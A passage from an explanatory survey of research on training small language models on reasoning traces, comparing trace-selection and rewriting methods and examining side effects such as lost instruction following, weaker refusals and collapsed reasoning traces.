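| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 41.6% | 30.8% | 87.7% | 78.5% |
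| ProRLv2-Qwen-1.5B | 52.6% | 35.2% | 90.6% | 79.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on AIME 2024 by 23 points, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 tries didn't change. The training made the model much more likely to solve problems it could already solve some of the time. It didn't noticeably expand the range of problems the model could solve, which trace training and pretraining had apparently set. The survey lists a 7B successor to DeepSeek's student at 69.8% on AIME 2024, 14 points above the original.

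More traces can also substitute for reinforcement learning, at least on questions close to the training data. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of DeepSeek's 7B student, one trained with reinforcement learning on physics problems and the other on a larger model's traces for the same problems. Both copies improved on every test. The copy trained on traces gained mostly on synthetic problems like those in its training data, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning did better on problems adapted from textbooks and research papers.

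## Choosing and rewriting traces to suit a small model

Training on a million long traces can improve even a 3B model, but few developers have that many. Some researchers have tried to get more from a few thousand traces by matching them to the student model. Their methods start from the idea that a useful trace contains something the student would not have written, but is close enough to the student's own writing that the student can learn from it.

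Surprisal measures that distance token by token. It is the amount that a single token adds to the training loss:

surprisal = −log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

In the cookie solution, the 8 after "4 × 2 =" might have a probability of 0.99 and a surprisal of 0.01. A token with a probability of 0.3 has a surprisal of 1.2, and one with a probability of 0.001, perhaps a sudden "Wait", has a surprisal of 6.9. Training on the "Wait" therefore changes the model a lot, while training on the 8 barely changes it. A trace's perplexity is the exponential of its average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the student is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

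### Mixing long traces with short ones

Li and colleagues, who found that the long-trace gap changes sign with model size, also tried the simplest compromise. Their Mix Distillation scores nothing and edits nothing. It takes the same 7,500 MATH problems and combines one long trace with every four short ones. A second version mixes traces from a 72B teacher and a 3B teacher in the same ratio. These are the averages over five maths tests:

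| Training data | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Long traces | 40.3 | 32.5 |
| Short traces | 43.4 | 33.1 |
| One long to four short | 45.9 | 35.1 |
| 72B teacher | 39.7 | 32.8 |
| 3B teacher | 39.4 | 31.2 |
| One from the 72B teacher to four from the 3B | 45.8 | 34.7 |

After training on the long-short mixture, the Qwen student's replies averaged 1,249 tokens, about twice as long as with short traces alone and a little over a third as long as with long traces alone. The replies still branched into second attempts, with words like "Alternatively", but then ended. Only one trace in five was long, but the long traces supplied around 60% of the training tokens if each kind of trace was about as long as the replies it led to.

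The gain from mixing teachers is harder to explain. The Qwen student scored about 39.5 with traces from either teacher alone and 45.8 with traces from both. Traces from a 3B teacher can't be too hard for a 3B student, so difficulty doesn't explain the gain. It might come from the variety of the traces or from chance.

### What a 30-question test can show

Two of the five tests have very few questions, so luck matters a lot here. The table gives the standard error of a typical score on the tests in this section, which is how far that score would usually be from the score on a much larger set of similar questions.

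| Test | Questions | Value of one question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 3.3 points | 4.0 points at a score of 5% |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 2.5 points | 7.7 points at 40% |
| Date questions | 111 | 0.9 points | 3.2 points at 87% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 points | 2.1 points at 65% |
| Question-answering samples | 1,000 | 0.1 points | 1.6 points at 58% |
| MATH, full test | 5,000 | 0.02 points | 0.7 points at 62% |

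Two students tend to miss the same questions, so the difference between their scores is somewhat less noisy than these figures suggest. The table leaves out the variation that would come from retraining each student with another random seed.

The Qwen student's lead over short traces is 2.6 points, and 1.5 of those come from getting three more AMC questions right. Its lead over long traces is 5.7 points, half of which comes from three AMC questions and two AIME questions. The Llama student's lead over short traces is 2.0 points, and three AMC questions again account for 1.5 of them. The result on the full MATH test still holds. There, the mixture beat short traces by 3.7 points for Qwen and 2.1 for Llama, which is too large a gain to be explained by the choice of questions.

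These results may still depend on the setup. Li and colleagues chose the one-in-five ratio because it gave the Qwen student its highest average on these same five tests, which inflates the result a little. When Lan and colleagues reran the long-short mixture on the same two students, it scored lower than short traces alone, by 3.2 points for Qwen and 2.1 for Llama. On MATH-500, the Qwen student scored 57.4% with the mixture and 62.2% with short traces. The mixture of large and small teachers still beat short traces, by 1.3 and 0.8 points. Lan and colleagues used a later version of the long-trace teacher, a batch size of 32 instead of 8, and a reply limit half as long. Any of these changes could have mattered, but a method that depends on such details isn't a safe default.

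Li and colleagues tested the mixtures on 3B students only, on mathematics only, and without an answer-only baseline.

### Blending two teachers into one

Mixing gives the student some traces that are too long and some that may be too thin. Lan and colleagues wanted traces in between, and they got them by blending the teachers themselves. Their long-trace and short-trace teachers, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, come from the same base model, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The blend takes a weighted average of every pair:

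blended weight = λ × instruct weight + (1 − λ) × reasoning weight

If a weight is 0.30 in the instruct model and 0.10 in the reasoning model, then with λ = 0.4 it becomes 0.18. Surprisingly, the resulting model works, and is often better than either parent.

The table shows how each blend did as a solver and as a teacher. The teacher columns are averages over the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, and the student columns are averages over seven tests.

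| Share of instruct teacher (λ) | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's tokens per reply | Qwen2.5-3B student | Llama-3.2-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 3,133 | 32.3 | 27.7 |
| 0.2 | 92.9% | 2,141 | 35.6 | 29.9 |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 1,192 | 38.5 | 32.1 |
| 0.6 | 87.9% | 612 | 39.1 | 32.7 |
| 0.8 | 85.3% | 575 | 39.2 | 32.5 |
| 1 | 84.5% | 516 | 37.8 | 30.7 |

At λ = 0.4 the blend is as accurate as the pure reasoning model, and its replies are well under half as long. Most of the change in style happens between 0.4 and 0.6, although Lan and colleagues describe the range as a smooth spectrum. In their sample problem, about bacteria that double every three minutes, blends up to 0.4 open with "Okay, let's see" and check the answer a second way, and those from 0.6 upwards write a numbered list of steps. The best students were trained on traces barely longer than the ordinary short ones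 but written by a slightly more accurate model.

### Scoring traces by the student's own probabilities

Lan and colleagues then let the student's probabilities decide which blend to use for each problem. They generate a trace from every blend, discard those with wrong answers, and keep the one with the highest SeqLSS, short for Sequential Learnable Surprisal Score. For each token, the score takes the surprisal S and a second number, U, which is the total probability that the student gives to tokens it ranks above this one. Then:

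SeqLSS = Σ S × (1 − U)⁴ / Σ S

Take a trace of three tokens:

| Student's probability for the token | Probability ranked above it (U) | Surprisal (S) | S × (1 − U)⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 4.61 | 0.00 |
| Total | | 6.73 | 1.03 |

The score is 1.03 / 6.73, or about 0.15. The first token is uncertain but still the student's top choice, so all of its surprisal counts toward the numerator. The third token is far down the student's list, so its surprisal adds nothing to the numerator but a great deal to the denominator.

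The score's formula heavily favors learnability, although Lan and colleagues present it as a balance between learnability and information. If every token in a trace is the student's first choice, U is always 0 and the score is 1, the maximum. No teacher trace could therefore score higher than one the student wrote itself by always taking the most probable token. Choosing the highest-scoring trace means choosing the one most familiar to the student, so anything new has to come from the pool of correct teacher traces.

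Selecting traces with SeqLSS raised the Qwen student's score to 40.2 and the Llama student's to 32.9. These scores are 2.4 and 2.2 points higher than with short traces, but only 1.0 and 0.2 points higher than with the best single blend. The best blend was different for the two students, so the scoring saves a developer from guessing which blend to use, but it requires generating several traces for every problem and running each through the student.

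SeqLSS's lead over other ways of choosing traces is less convincing than it looks. With the same pool of traces, SeqLSS averaged 47.1 on five tests, compared with 44.9 for choosing the trace with the lowest perplexity and 44.0 for choosing at random. Most of that lead comes from the Minerva problems, where all the rival methods scored between 16% and 19%. Students trained on any single blend scored 22% to 27% on Minerva, so a random mixture of the same traces should not fall to 19%, and something else probably differed between the runs. Without Minerva, the lead over lowest perplexity shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.0.

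Lan and colleagues sampled replies 16 times on AIME and AMC and four times on the other tests, which is more careful than most work in this area. Repeated sampling averages out the randomness in the replies, but not the variation that comes from using only 30 AIME questions and a single trained student. The Llama student's AIME score rose from 4.0% with short traces to 6.9% with selected ones, a gain of less than one question.

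Both students have 3B parameters, and the study has no answer-only or untuned baseline. GPQA is the only clearly non-mathematical test, where the gain over short traces was 3.7 points for Qwen and 0.6 for Llama. The lack of an untuned baseline matters most, because the Qwen student's best MATH-500 score was 66.2%, and Bondarenko and colleagues measured 66% for the same model with no extra training. Their prompts and settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that careful selection mostly avoided the accuracy loss that long traces cause in a model this size.

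### Keeping the traces that lead to the answer

A trace can also be judged by what it does for the answer. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* had shown in 2022 that more traces per question help. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, asked whether a few well-chosen ones would do better. Their method, MoRSD, filters the traces that GPT-3 wrote for each question in three rounds:

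1. It removes traces with wrong answers until the share of correct ones reaches a set threshold.
2. It compares the remaining traces by the three-word sequences they share and drops one of the most similar pair, repeating until six are left.
3. It keeps the three with the lowest "rationale difficulty".

Rationale difficulty is the student's perplexity on the correct answer after reading the trace, divided by its perplexity on the answer with no trace. If the student gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.05 from the question alone and 0.5 after the trace, the perplexities are 20 and 2 and the difficulty is 0.1. The ratio doesn't measure how familiar the trace itself is to the student. A trace that states the answer in its last line will also get a low difficulty score, even if the reasoning before it is poor.

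The students were Flan-T5 models from 60 million to 3 billion parameters. The table compares selection with training on unselected traces, averaged over eight tests that cover arithmetic, general knowledge, dates and tracking shuffled objects:

| Student | Gain from selection | Gain without the object-tracking test |
|---|---|---|
| 60M | 4.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 250M | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| 780M | 3.7 | 2.7 |
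| 3B | 12.3 | 5.9 |

This is the widest range of sizes in this group of studies, and the gain is positive at every size. But much of the gain comes from object tracking, where scores are erratic. Without selection, the 780M student scored 89% and the 3B student only 43%. All the arithmetic scores were very low, and the best GSM8K result was 10.2%.

When Yan and colleagues removed the difficulty round for the 60M student, its scores on object tracking and StrategyQA did not change, but its SingleEq score fell from 9.2% to 2.0%, a drop of 11 correct answers out of 152 questions. Removing the accuracy round also had mixed effects, raising the object tracking score by seven points and lowering most other scores.

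MoRSD keeps some traces that led GPT-3 to a wrong answer, but it always trains on the correct answer after them. Using GPT-3's own answers instead lowered the 250M student's scores by 3.5 to 4.5 points on four tests. This agrees with the maintenance experiment, in which traces paired with wrong answers did harm. Keeping the flawed traces gained 0.5 to 1.3 points over using only correct ones, which is within the noise.

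The main comparisons have no answer-only baseline, though there is a rough substitute for dates. Ho and colleagues trained a Flan-T5 model of about the same size as the 780M student on answers alone, and it scored 82.9%. MoRSD scored 89.2%, which is seven more correct answers.

### Editing the student's own attempts

Selection is limited to existing traces. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) introduces REDIST, which edits the student's own attempts. This is a different group from the one behind Mix Distillation. The task is multi-hop question answering, in which the model answers a question by connecting facts from several of the passages it is given, for instance to compare the nationalities of two films' directors.

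The student first answers each training question four times. If the student got a question right, a second model, usually Qwen3-14B, improves the attempt using only the question and the passages. If the student got it wrong, the second model also sees the correct answer and repairs the reasoning. In both cases, the second model writes four versions. An untrained copy of the student then reads each version and answers the question. REDIST keeps the versions that lead this copy to the right answer and picks the one that makes that answer most probable. This signal is close to MoRSD's, so REDIST guards against the same loophole by deleting traces that simply announce the answer.

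REDIST changes about 1% of the tokens when it edits a correct attempt, compared with 30% when it repairs an incorrect one. It produced 1,004 repairs from 4,000 MuSiQue questions, and each repaired trace appears four times in the training data, so repairs make up about 60% of the examples the student sees. The method does improve correct attempts, but in practice it mostly teaches the student from its own mistakes.

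These are the exact-match scores for Qwen3-8B after training on MuSiQue questions, with two other question sets to test transfer:

| Training data | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 34.2% | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| Student's own correct attempts, unedited | 42.6% | 52.1% | 51.2% |
| Teacher's traces, lowest surprisal | 54.6% | 60.0% | 59.7% |
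| Rewrites made without the student's attempt | 55.4% | 48.3% | 57.0% |
| REDIST | 58.4% | 68.6% | 63.3% |

Answer-only training is a strong baseline on MuSiQue itself. REDIST leads it there by 2.2 points, which is smaller than the uncertainty because the 95% interval on each score is about six points wide. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, REDIST leads by 20.7 points. The Bangla experiments showed the same difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions.

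The split depends on the source, though. When Li, Shi and colleagues trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA and tested on MuSiQue, answer-only training raised the score from 34.2% to 48.2%, and REDIST reached 53.6%.

The result held when the student was Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B or either of two small Gemma models from Google. REDIST beat answer-only training by 2.2 to 4.5 points on MuSiQue and by 19 to 27 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Some of the gain over the untuned Qwen models probably comes from better formatting, because a Qwen reply without a properly marked answer scored zero. Untuned Qwen3-4B scored only 22.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, less than half the 8B model's score.

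Rewrites made without the student's attempts scored 20 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA than edits of those attempts, which suggests that editing the student's own words matters. But the ordinary teacher traces in the table were also made without the student's attempts, and they scored 60%. The harm may have come from the questions that the student got wrong. For these, the rewriting model saw the answer but had no attempt to correct, so it had to reason backwards from the answer.

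REDIST's lead over the best competing method also depends on the rewriting model. The competitor, which also rewrites the student's attempts, scored 63.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA with Qwen3-14B as the rewriter. REDIST scored between 62.0% and 68.6% with seven different rewriters, and did best with Qwen3-14B. It still reached 67.0% with Qwen3-8B, the student's own starting model, so a developer may not need a larger teacher to do the rewriting.

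Finally, REDIST adds a separate loss on the answer tokens, with a weight of 15%, because the answer is such a small part of each example. This made little difference on MuSiQue or HotpotQA but raised the 2WikiMultiHopQA score from 65.2% to 68.6%. The model needs training on both the trace and the answer, since the 2WikiMultiHopQA score fell to 41.7% when all the loss was on the answer tokens, with the trace still present as context, and to 47.8% when none of it was.

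Li, Shi and colleagues ran no mathematics tests, so REDIST and the blended teachers have never met on the same ground.

### Perplexity, length and rewriting, one at a time

The methods described so far change several things at once. *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (Zhao and Yan, April 2026) varies three of them separately for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The task is to decide whether one event in a sentence caused another, and small models nearly always answer yes. The untuned student was right on about 95% of the pairs with a causal link and 11% of those without. Zhao and Yan set out to reduce this bias, which they measure as the gap between the two accuracies, here about 84 points.

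They first collected correct traces from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and, for each question, picked the one with the lower perplexity for the student. This left a bias of 39.3 points. Always using Llama's traces left a smaller bias of 34.1 points, even though their average perplexity was slightly higher. The student learned more from Llama's longer traces, which explained the passage in more detail.

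Next came length and rewriting. For the rewriting, the student itself reworded each trace before training, to bring the text closer to its own style. Lower bias is better:

| Source of the traces | Average tokens | Perplexity, before and after rewriting | Bias, before and after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 242 | 2.76 / 2.75 | 59.8 / 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 317 | 2.35 / 2.36 | 34.7 / 42.8 |
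| Llama-3.1-8B, shown examples from a large reasoning model | 482 | 3.43 / 3.42 | 30.6 / 24.4 |

Bias fell as the traces got longer, and the traces with the highest perplexity gave the best results. The perplexity result counts against any rule that prefers familiar text. The length result only weakly challenges the finding that small students do badly with long traces, because 482 tokens would count as a short trace in the mathematics experiments.

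Rewriting helped with the shortest and longest traces and hurt with the medium ones, where the bias rose by eight points. Zhao and Yan suggest that rewriting helps only when it doesn't raise perplexity. They wrote a new prompt that lowered the medium traces' perplexity to 2.34, and the bias fell to 33.8. Perplexity and bias moved in the same direction in all four cases, but the changes in perplexity are about 0.01, far too small to plausibly cause an eight-point change in bias. The rewriting must have changed something that hardly affects perplexity, such as which details the trace kept.

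Bias is also a poor guide on its own, since a model that guessed at random would have none. These three experiments report only the bias. For the final recipe, which uses the longest traces and rewrites them, Zhao and Yan also give the average of the two accuracies:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, bias | Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B, bias | Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 83.5 | 53.0% | 76.4 | 55.6% |
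| Answers only | 66.7 | 56.7% | 56.6 | 55.7% |
| Long traces, not rewritten | 23.4 | 56.5% | 17.1 | 55.5% |
| Long traces, rewritten | 6.3 | 66.0% | 9.1 | 63.4% |

Without rewriting, the traces removed most of the bias and left accuracy no better than answer-only training did. The students had learned to say no more often without learning when to say it. Rewriting then added 9.5 points of accuracy for Qwen and 7.9 for Llama. With 2,400 to 4,900 test questions in each of five rounds, those gains are far outside the sampling noise. (The paper's text gives Qwen's bias without rewriting as 30.4, against 23.4 in its table, but either figure leaves rewriting well ahead.)

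The trained students also kept their advantage on two other sets of causal questions and on whole passages where the two events appear in different sentences. On the passages, Qwen's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 69.9% and Llama's from 51.6% to 59.5%.

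## What a small model loses when it is trained on steps

Most of the scores so far come from the kind of problem the traces teach. People also ask a small assistant to follow instructions, recall facts and refuse dangerous requests, and step-by-step training can change how well it does these things.

The clearest early measurement came from Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*. They had an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 family write 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 grade-school maths questions from GSM8K, and kept the 130,000 that reached the right answer. They trained Flan-T5 at four sizes on this data alone. Some training examples gave only the answer, and some put four solved problems before the question. They measured general ability with BIG-Bench Hard.

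| Student | GSM8K, before and after | BIG-Bench Hard with steps | BIG-Bench Hard, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 3.0% / 13.4% | 25.9% / 0.1% | 24.2% / 3.1% |
| 760M | 6.9% / 20.2% | 30.9% / 0.3% | 30.3% / 6.5% |
| 3B | 13.5% / 22.4% | 35.8% / 0.0% | 39.9% / 3.2% |
| 11B | 16.1% / 27.1% | 41.8% / 0.0% | 47.4% / 19.6% |

Every student model gained 9 to 13 points on GSM8K, and most of the gain carried over to three other sets of word problems. But on BIG-Bench Hard, every student's score fell to zero when it answered step by step and by more than half when it answered directly.

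Fu, Peng and colleagues attribute this to model capacity. In their account, a very large model has enough capacity to spread over many tasks, while a small one has a limited amount, which training can move from general skills to one target skill. The specialised 11B student averaged 40.8% across the four maths sets, ahead of Google's 137B LaMDA at 35.9%.

The zeros don't fit well with the idea that ability moved from one task to the other. Guessing alone scores at least 22% on BIG-Bench Hard, so a model at 0.0% must be failing to give valid answers at all. If ability were moving, the loss and the gain should also have happened together, but the 3B student's step-by-step score was already zero at the first checkpoint, after 10,000 examples, while its maths score climbed gradually until about 90,000.

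*Improving Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fu, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, reports that the student models still wrote sensible replies to BIG-Bench Hard questions after one pass over the data. For much of that first pass, sensible replies were probably scoring zero because they no longer ended in an answer that the scoring method could detect. After two or three passes, the models wrote meaningless tokens such as rows of blank spaces, so the problem was no longer just the answer format.

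### Moved or overwritten

The alternative explanation is forgetting. Training adjusts the weights to suit maths problems, and nothing in the data corrects the side effects on other tasks. Both explanations predict that maths-only training weakens other skills, but they differ on the effect of adding other data. If capacity is the limit, keeping the other skills should make the model worse at maths, whereas if forgetting is the cause, a mixture should preserve both with fairly little loss.

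Results from general training mixtures favour forgetting over limited capacity as the explanation for the loss. When the CoT Collection project trained Flan-T5 on traces from 1,060 tasks, the model's step-by-step scores on BIG-Bench Hard rose and its direct scores changed by less than two points, although the project's more forgiving scoring exaggerates the contrast. Removing the traces from Google's Flan mixture lowered the MMLU score, whereas freeing capacity should have raised it. The Chinese Bloom model, with a large share of traces in its data, lost only 0.2 points on average.

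Later models also show that the small models of 2023 were far from the limit of what models their size could learn. The thesis lists Mistral 7B at 52.1% on GSM8K after general pretraining, almost twice the score of the specialised 11B student.

A newer experiment repeated the maths-only design with long traces. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RedStar*, trained Qwen instruct models on up to a million long maths traces and tested them on HelloBench, which covers long-form writing such as summaries and chat, and on SedarEval, 1,000 varied questions that a grading model marks against a rubric. These are the 7B model's scores:

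| Test | Untuned | After a million maths traces |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five maths tests | 31.0 | 41.7 |
| HelloBench | 83.2 | 37.6 |
| SedarEval | 57.6 | 26.0 |

The 14B model's general scores also fell, but more gradually. The capacity view predicts this difference, though it may also arise because a larger model needs smaller changes to its weights to learn the same traces. Xu and colleagues conclude that long-trace training "does not hinder general task performance", but this is false for their own 7B model. They base the conclusion on a 32B model trained on about 20,000 traces, only about a fifth of them on maths.

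### Instructions about format and length

A user may want an answer in fewer than 500 words, without commas, or in exactly three bullet points. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025; a different Fu) built a test called MathIF from 420 maths problems, each with one to three such instructions that a program can check. A reply counts as compliant only if it obeys every instruction in the prompt. The team then trained four Qwen models on 18,000 long traces from QwQ-32B.

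| Student | Compliant replies, before and after | Average of five maths tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% / 7.9% | 1.2% / 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% / 7.9% | 13.6% / 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% / 7.9% | 18.9% / 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% / 8.1% | 20.7% / 29.1% |

Fu, Gu and colleagues call the drop slight but consistent. Only Qwen2.5-7B's drop is convincing, though, from 67 compliant replies to 33. The other three students lost between six and nine, which could be chance. Three of the four finished on exactly 33, which looks like the number of prompts that an ordinary maths solution satisfies by accident. Models that start near that floor can't drop much, so this design probably understates the damage to a model that follows instructions well.

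Larger models that began as good instruction followers lost much more. On IFEval, another set of checkable instructions, a 32B Qwen model fell from 81.0% to 58.0% after training on about a thousand long traces, and the 32B model of Xu and colleagues fell from 80.2% to 55.5%. I expect a 7B instruct model to lose at least as much, but these figures are only for 32B models.

Adding extra instructions to the prompt also lowers accuracy on the maths itself. On MathIF, accuracy fell by 16 to 23 points for DeepSeek's students of 1.5B to 14B, which learned from traces without reinforcement learning, but by only 3 to 11 points for Qwen3 models of 0.6B to 14B.

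Part of the loss comes from writing out steps, regardless of training. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) prompted 14 models to reason before replying and found that 13 of them did worse on IFEval. Llama3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0% with no change to its weights. One plausible cause is that a long trace separates the instruction from the final answer. Fu, Gu and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek's 1.5B student model by repeating the instruction at the end of the trace. Compliance rose from 17.1% to 21.7%, but the share of correct solutions fell from 31.7% to 22.4%.

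Training on reasoning traces doesn't always make a model worse at following instructions. DeepSeek's 7B student followed every instruction in 26.4% of its replies, compared with 9.0% for Qwen's own 7B maths instruct model. The two models were trained differently throughout, but DeepSeek's student separates its reasoning from its answer, and Fu, Gu and colleagues suspect that this helps a model keep to the requested format.

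### Facts and refusals

The direct evidence on factual accuracy comes from Xu and colleagues' 32B model, which is above the size limit used here. Training on maths and code traces raised its accuracy from 64.6% to 74.9% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and from 22.9% to 27.5% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On reading comprehension questions from high-school English exams, its accuracy fell from 91.0% to 77.7%.

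This can't be assumed to hold at 7B, where the same group's general scores collapsed. SedarEval includes questions about obscure facts, so the 7B model's drop may partly reflect lost knowledge, but the total score doesn't separate forgotten facts from badly written replies.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's 8B Llama student, before any further tuning, complied with 44% of 288 harmful requests in its final answers. That is a high rate for a public model, but we can't tell what effect the traces had without the same measurement on the Llama model that DeepSeek started from. The data may have removed a habit of refusing, or just never taught one.

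The same work used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. After fifteen rounds of further tuning on harmless data, the probe worked as well as before at the end of the user's request. But at the point where the model starts its reasoning, the separation shrank to 60–70% of its original size after tuning on ordinary instructions, and to 80–89% after tuning on GSM8K. The model's internal activity evidently still distinguishes harmful requests, but the signal is weaker when the model begins to respond. A developer might therefore be able to restore refusals with fairly little data, though the experiment didn't try this.

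### Direct answers and other languages

After maths-only training, the 11B Flan-T5 student kept 41% of its direct-answer score on BIG-Bench Hard, and the 250M student kept only 13%. This is still the starkest measured loss of the ability to answer without steps. Studies of students trained on long traces usually test them with steps, so a similar loss today could easily go unnoticed.

Fu, Peng and colleagues also found that when they trained the 3B student only on questions without worked examples, it gradually stopped benefiting from such examples in the prompt. Training it on prompts that contained worked examples let it handle prompts with or without them, so they recommend mixing the formats.

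The evidence is mixed on whether training on traces in one language harms a model's performance in another. The 8B model trained on Polish traces lost about half or more of its score on hard English reasoning, while the 11B model kept its English score when the traces were detailed. Xu and colleagues trained a 32B model on traces only in English, and it solved 48 of 60 problems from a Chinese entrance exam for graduate study, as many as DeepSeek-R1. They give no score for the model before training, so it is unclear whether the traces improved its maths in Chinese. A maths exam also doesn't measure whether a model still writes or translates well in its second language.

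### The cost of longer replies

The 3B student averaged 576 tokens per reply after training on short traces and 3,385 after training on long ones, so the long-trace version costs nearly six times as much to run. At 30 tokens a second, a user would wait 19 seconds for an average reply from the short-trace version and almost two minutes for one from the long-trace version.

One drawback of using a small training set may be longer replies. The smallest set that Luo and colleagues used produced the student models with the longest replies.

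Much of the extra text is waste. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) examined models trained on 1,000 questions with either fairly short traces from Google's Gemini or longer ones from DeepSeek-R1. In the 1.5B model trained on the longer traces, repetition accounted for over 60% of the wrong answers. A reply that repeats itself tends to run to the token limit, so these failures also use a lot of compute.

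Reinforcement learning can trim the length. Fu, Gu and colleagues continued training DeepSeek's 1.5B student on maths problems and gave no reward to replies above a set length:

| Longest rewarded reply | Average of five maths tests | Compliant replies on MathIF |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36.1% | 17.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 28.7% | 19.1% |
| 2,000 tokens | 36.3% | 16.4% |
| 4,000 tokens | 40.0% | 16.9% |
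| 8,000 tokens | 39.8% | 14.3% |

Raising the token limit above 4,000 brought no further gain in maths. At 2,000 tokens the model still matched the original score, but at 1,000 it lost seven points. Shorter replies obeyed more instructions, as Fu, Gu and colleagues expect, but the highest and lowest compliance counts differed by only 20 prompts out of 420.

### Reasoning models that stop reasoning

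Training a model on data without steps can also cause losses. Many developers take a model that already reasons and tune it on their own questions and answers, which rarely include traces. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, did this with four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B, DeepSeek's 8B Llama student and Nvidia's Nemotron-7B. They used 2,674 chemistry questions, each with a short explanation and an answer in the reply but no separate trace. They tuned each model with LoRA for three passes, with two random seeds, and tested it on 256 questions from each of three sets.

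They counted how many replies contained a complete trace, meaning one that isn't empty, that reaches its closing marker and that a program can separate from the answer. The table uses each model's default format for examples without a trace:

| Model | Chemistry: complete traces, before and after | Chemistry: accuracy | GSM8K: complete traces | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73% / 0% | 28.9% / 54.1% | 98% / 60% | 95.3% / 79.5% |
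| Olmo-3-7B | 84% / 59% | 23.8% / 19.9% | 100% / 45% | 96.5% / 41.4% |
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B | 57% / 0% | 32.4% / 54.5% | 94% / 59% | 85.9% / 69.9% |
| Nemotron-7B | 73% / 0% | 34.0% / 53.5% | 100% / 99% | 94.5% / 92.4% |

On chemistry, three of the models became much more accurate after tuning but almost entirely stopped writing the long, separate reasoning traces that their developers had trained them to write. The tuning would look like a success if judged only by chemistry accuracy. The replies still include an explanation, so the models still write out some of their working.

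The damage on GSM8K is more worrying because the tuning data contained no grade-school maths. Twist and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B still correctly answered 98% of the GSM8K questions where it wrote a complete trace, and concluded that the model had mostly become less likely to reason rather than worse at reasoning.

The breakdown of the failures suggests a slightly different explanation, that nearly all of Qwen's loss came from starting a trace and not finishing it. After tuning, 22% of its GSM8K replies had an empty trace and 18% had a trace that began but never closed. Olmo's figures imply that replies with an unclosed trace were essentially never right. If the same was true of Qwen, about 94% of its replies with an empty trace must have been right to produce its overall accuracy of 79.5%, so skipping the trace lowered its accuracy very little on these easy problems.

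Olmo has a more severe form of the same problem. Over half of its GSM8K replies had unclosed traces, and in almost all of those the model stopped mid-reasoning before reaching the token limit. The missing traces themselves seem to matter only in DeepSeek's Llama student, since it was right on 76% of the questions with a trace and, by the same arithmetic, on about 61% without one.

The loss also occurs in a larger model and outside chemistry. Qwen3-14B stopped reasoning on chemistry questions too, and Qwen3-8B stopped reasoning on GSM8K after tuning on maths problems without traces. In the work on refusals, DeepSeek's distilled Llama model completed a trace in at most 50 of 676 replies after tuning on ordinary instructions.

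### Remedies for lost traces

The easiest fix is to change the format of the training examples. When a reply has no reasoning trace, the developer can either insert an empty trace or leave out the trace markers. Twist and colleagues found that the better choice varies by model and isn't always the default. Qwen3-8B inserts an empty trace by default, but leaving it out kept the tuned model's GSM8K accuracy at 96.3%. Olmo omits the markers by default, and inserting an empty trace raised its accuracy from 41.4% to 74.8%.

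They also compared three changes to the training itself. One inserts the empty trace but leaves it out of the loss, so that the model earns nothing for predicting it. The next leaves out the question as well, so that only the reply counts. The last has GPT-5 mini write a short trace for each example. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Model and test | Ordinary tuning | Empty trace left out of the loss | Only the reply counts | Traces from GPT-5 mini |
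|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 54.1% | 42.8% | 45.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 19.9% | 20.7% | 31.8% | 10.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 41.4% | 64.8% | 49.8% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B, chemistry | 54.5% | 41.8% | 38.9% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B, GSM8K | 69.9% | 71.7% | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| Nemotron-7B, chemistry | 53.5% | 44.3% | 50.0% | 44.7% |
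| Nemotron-7B, GSM8K | 92.4% | 94.7% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

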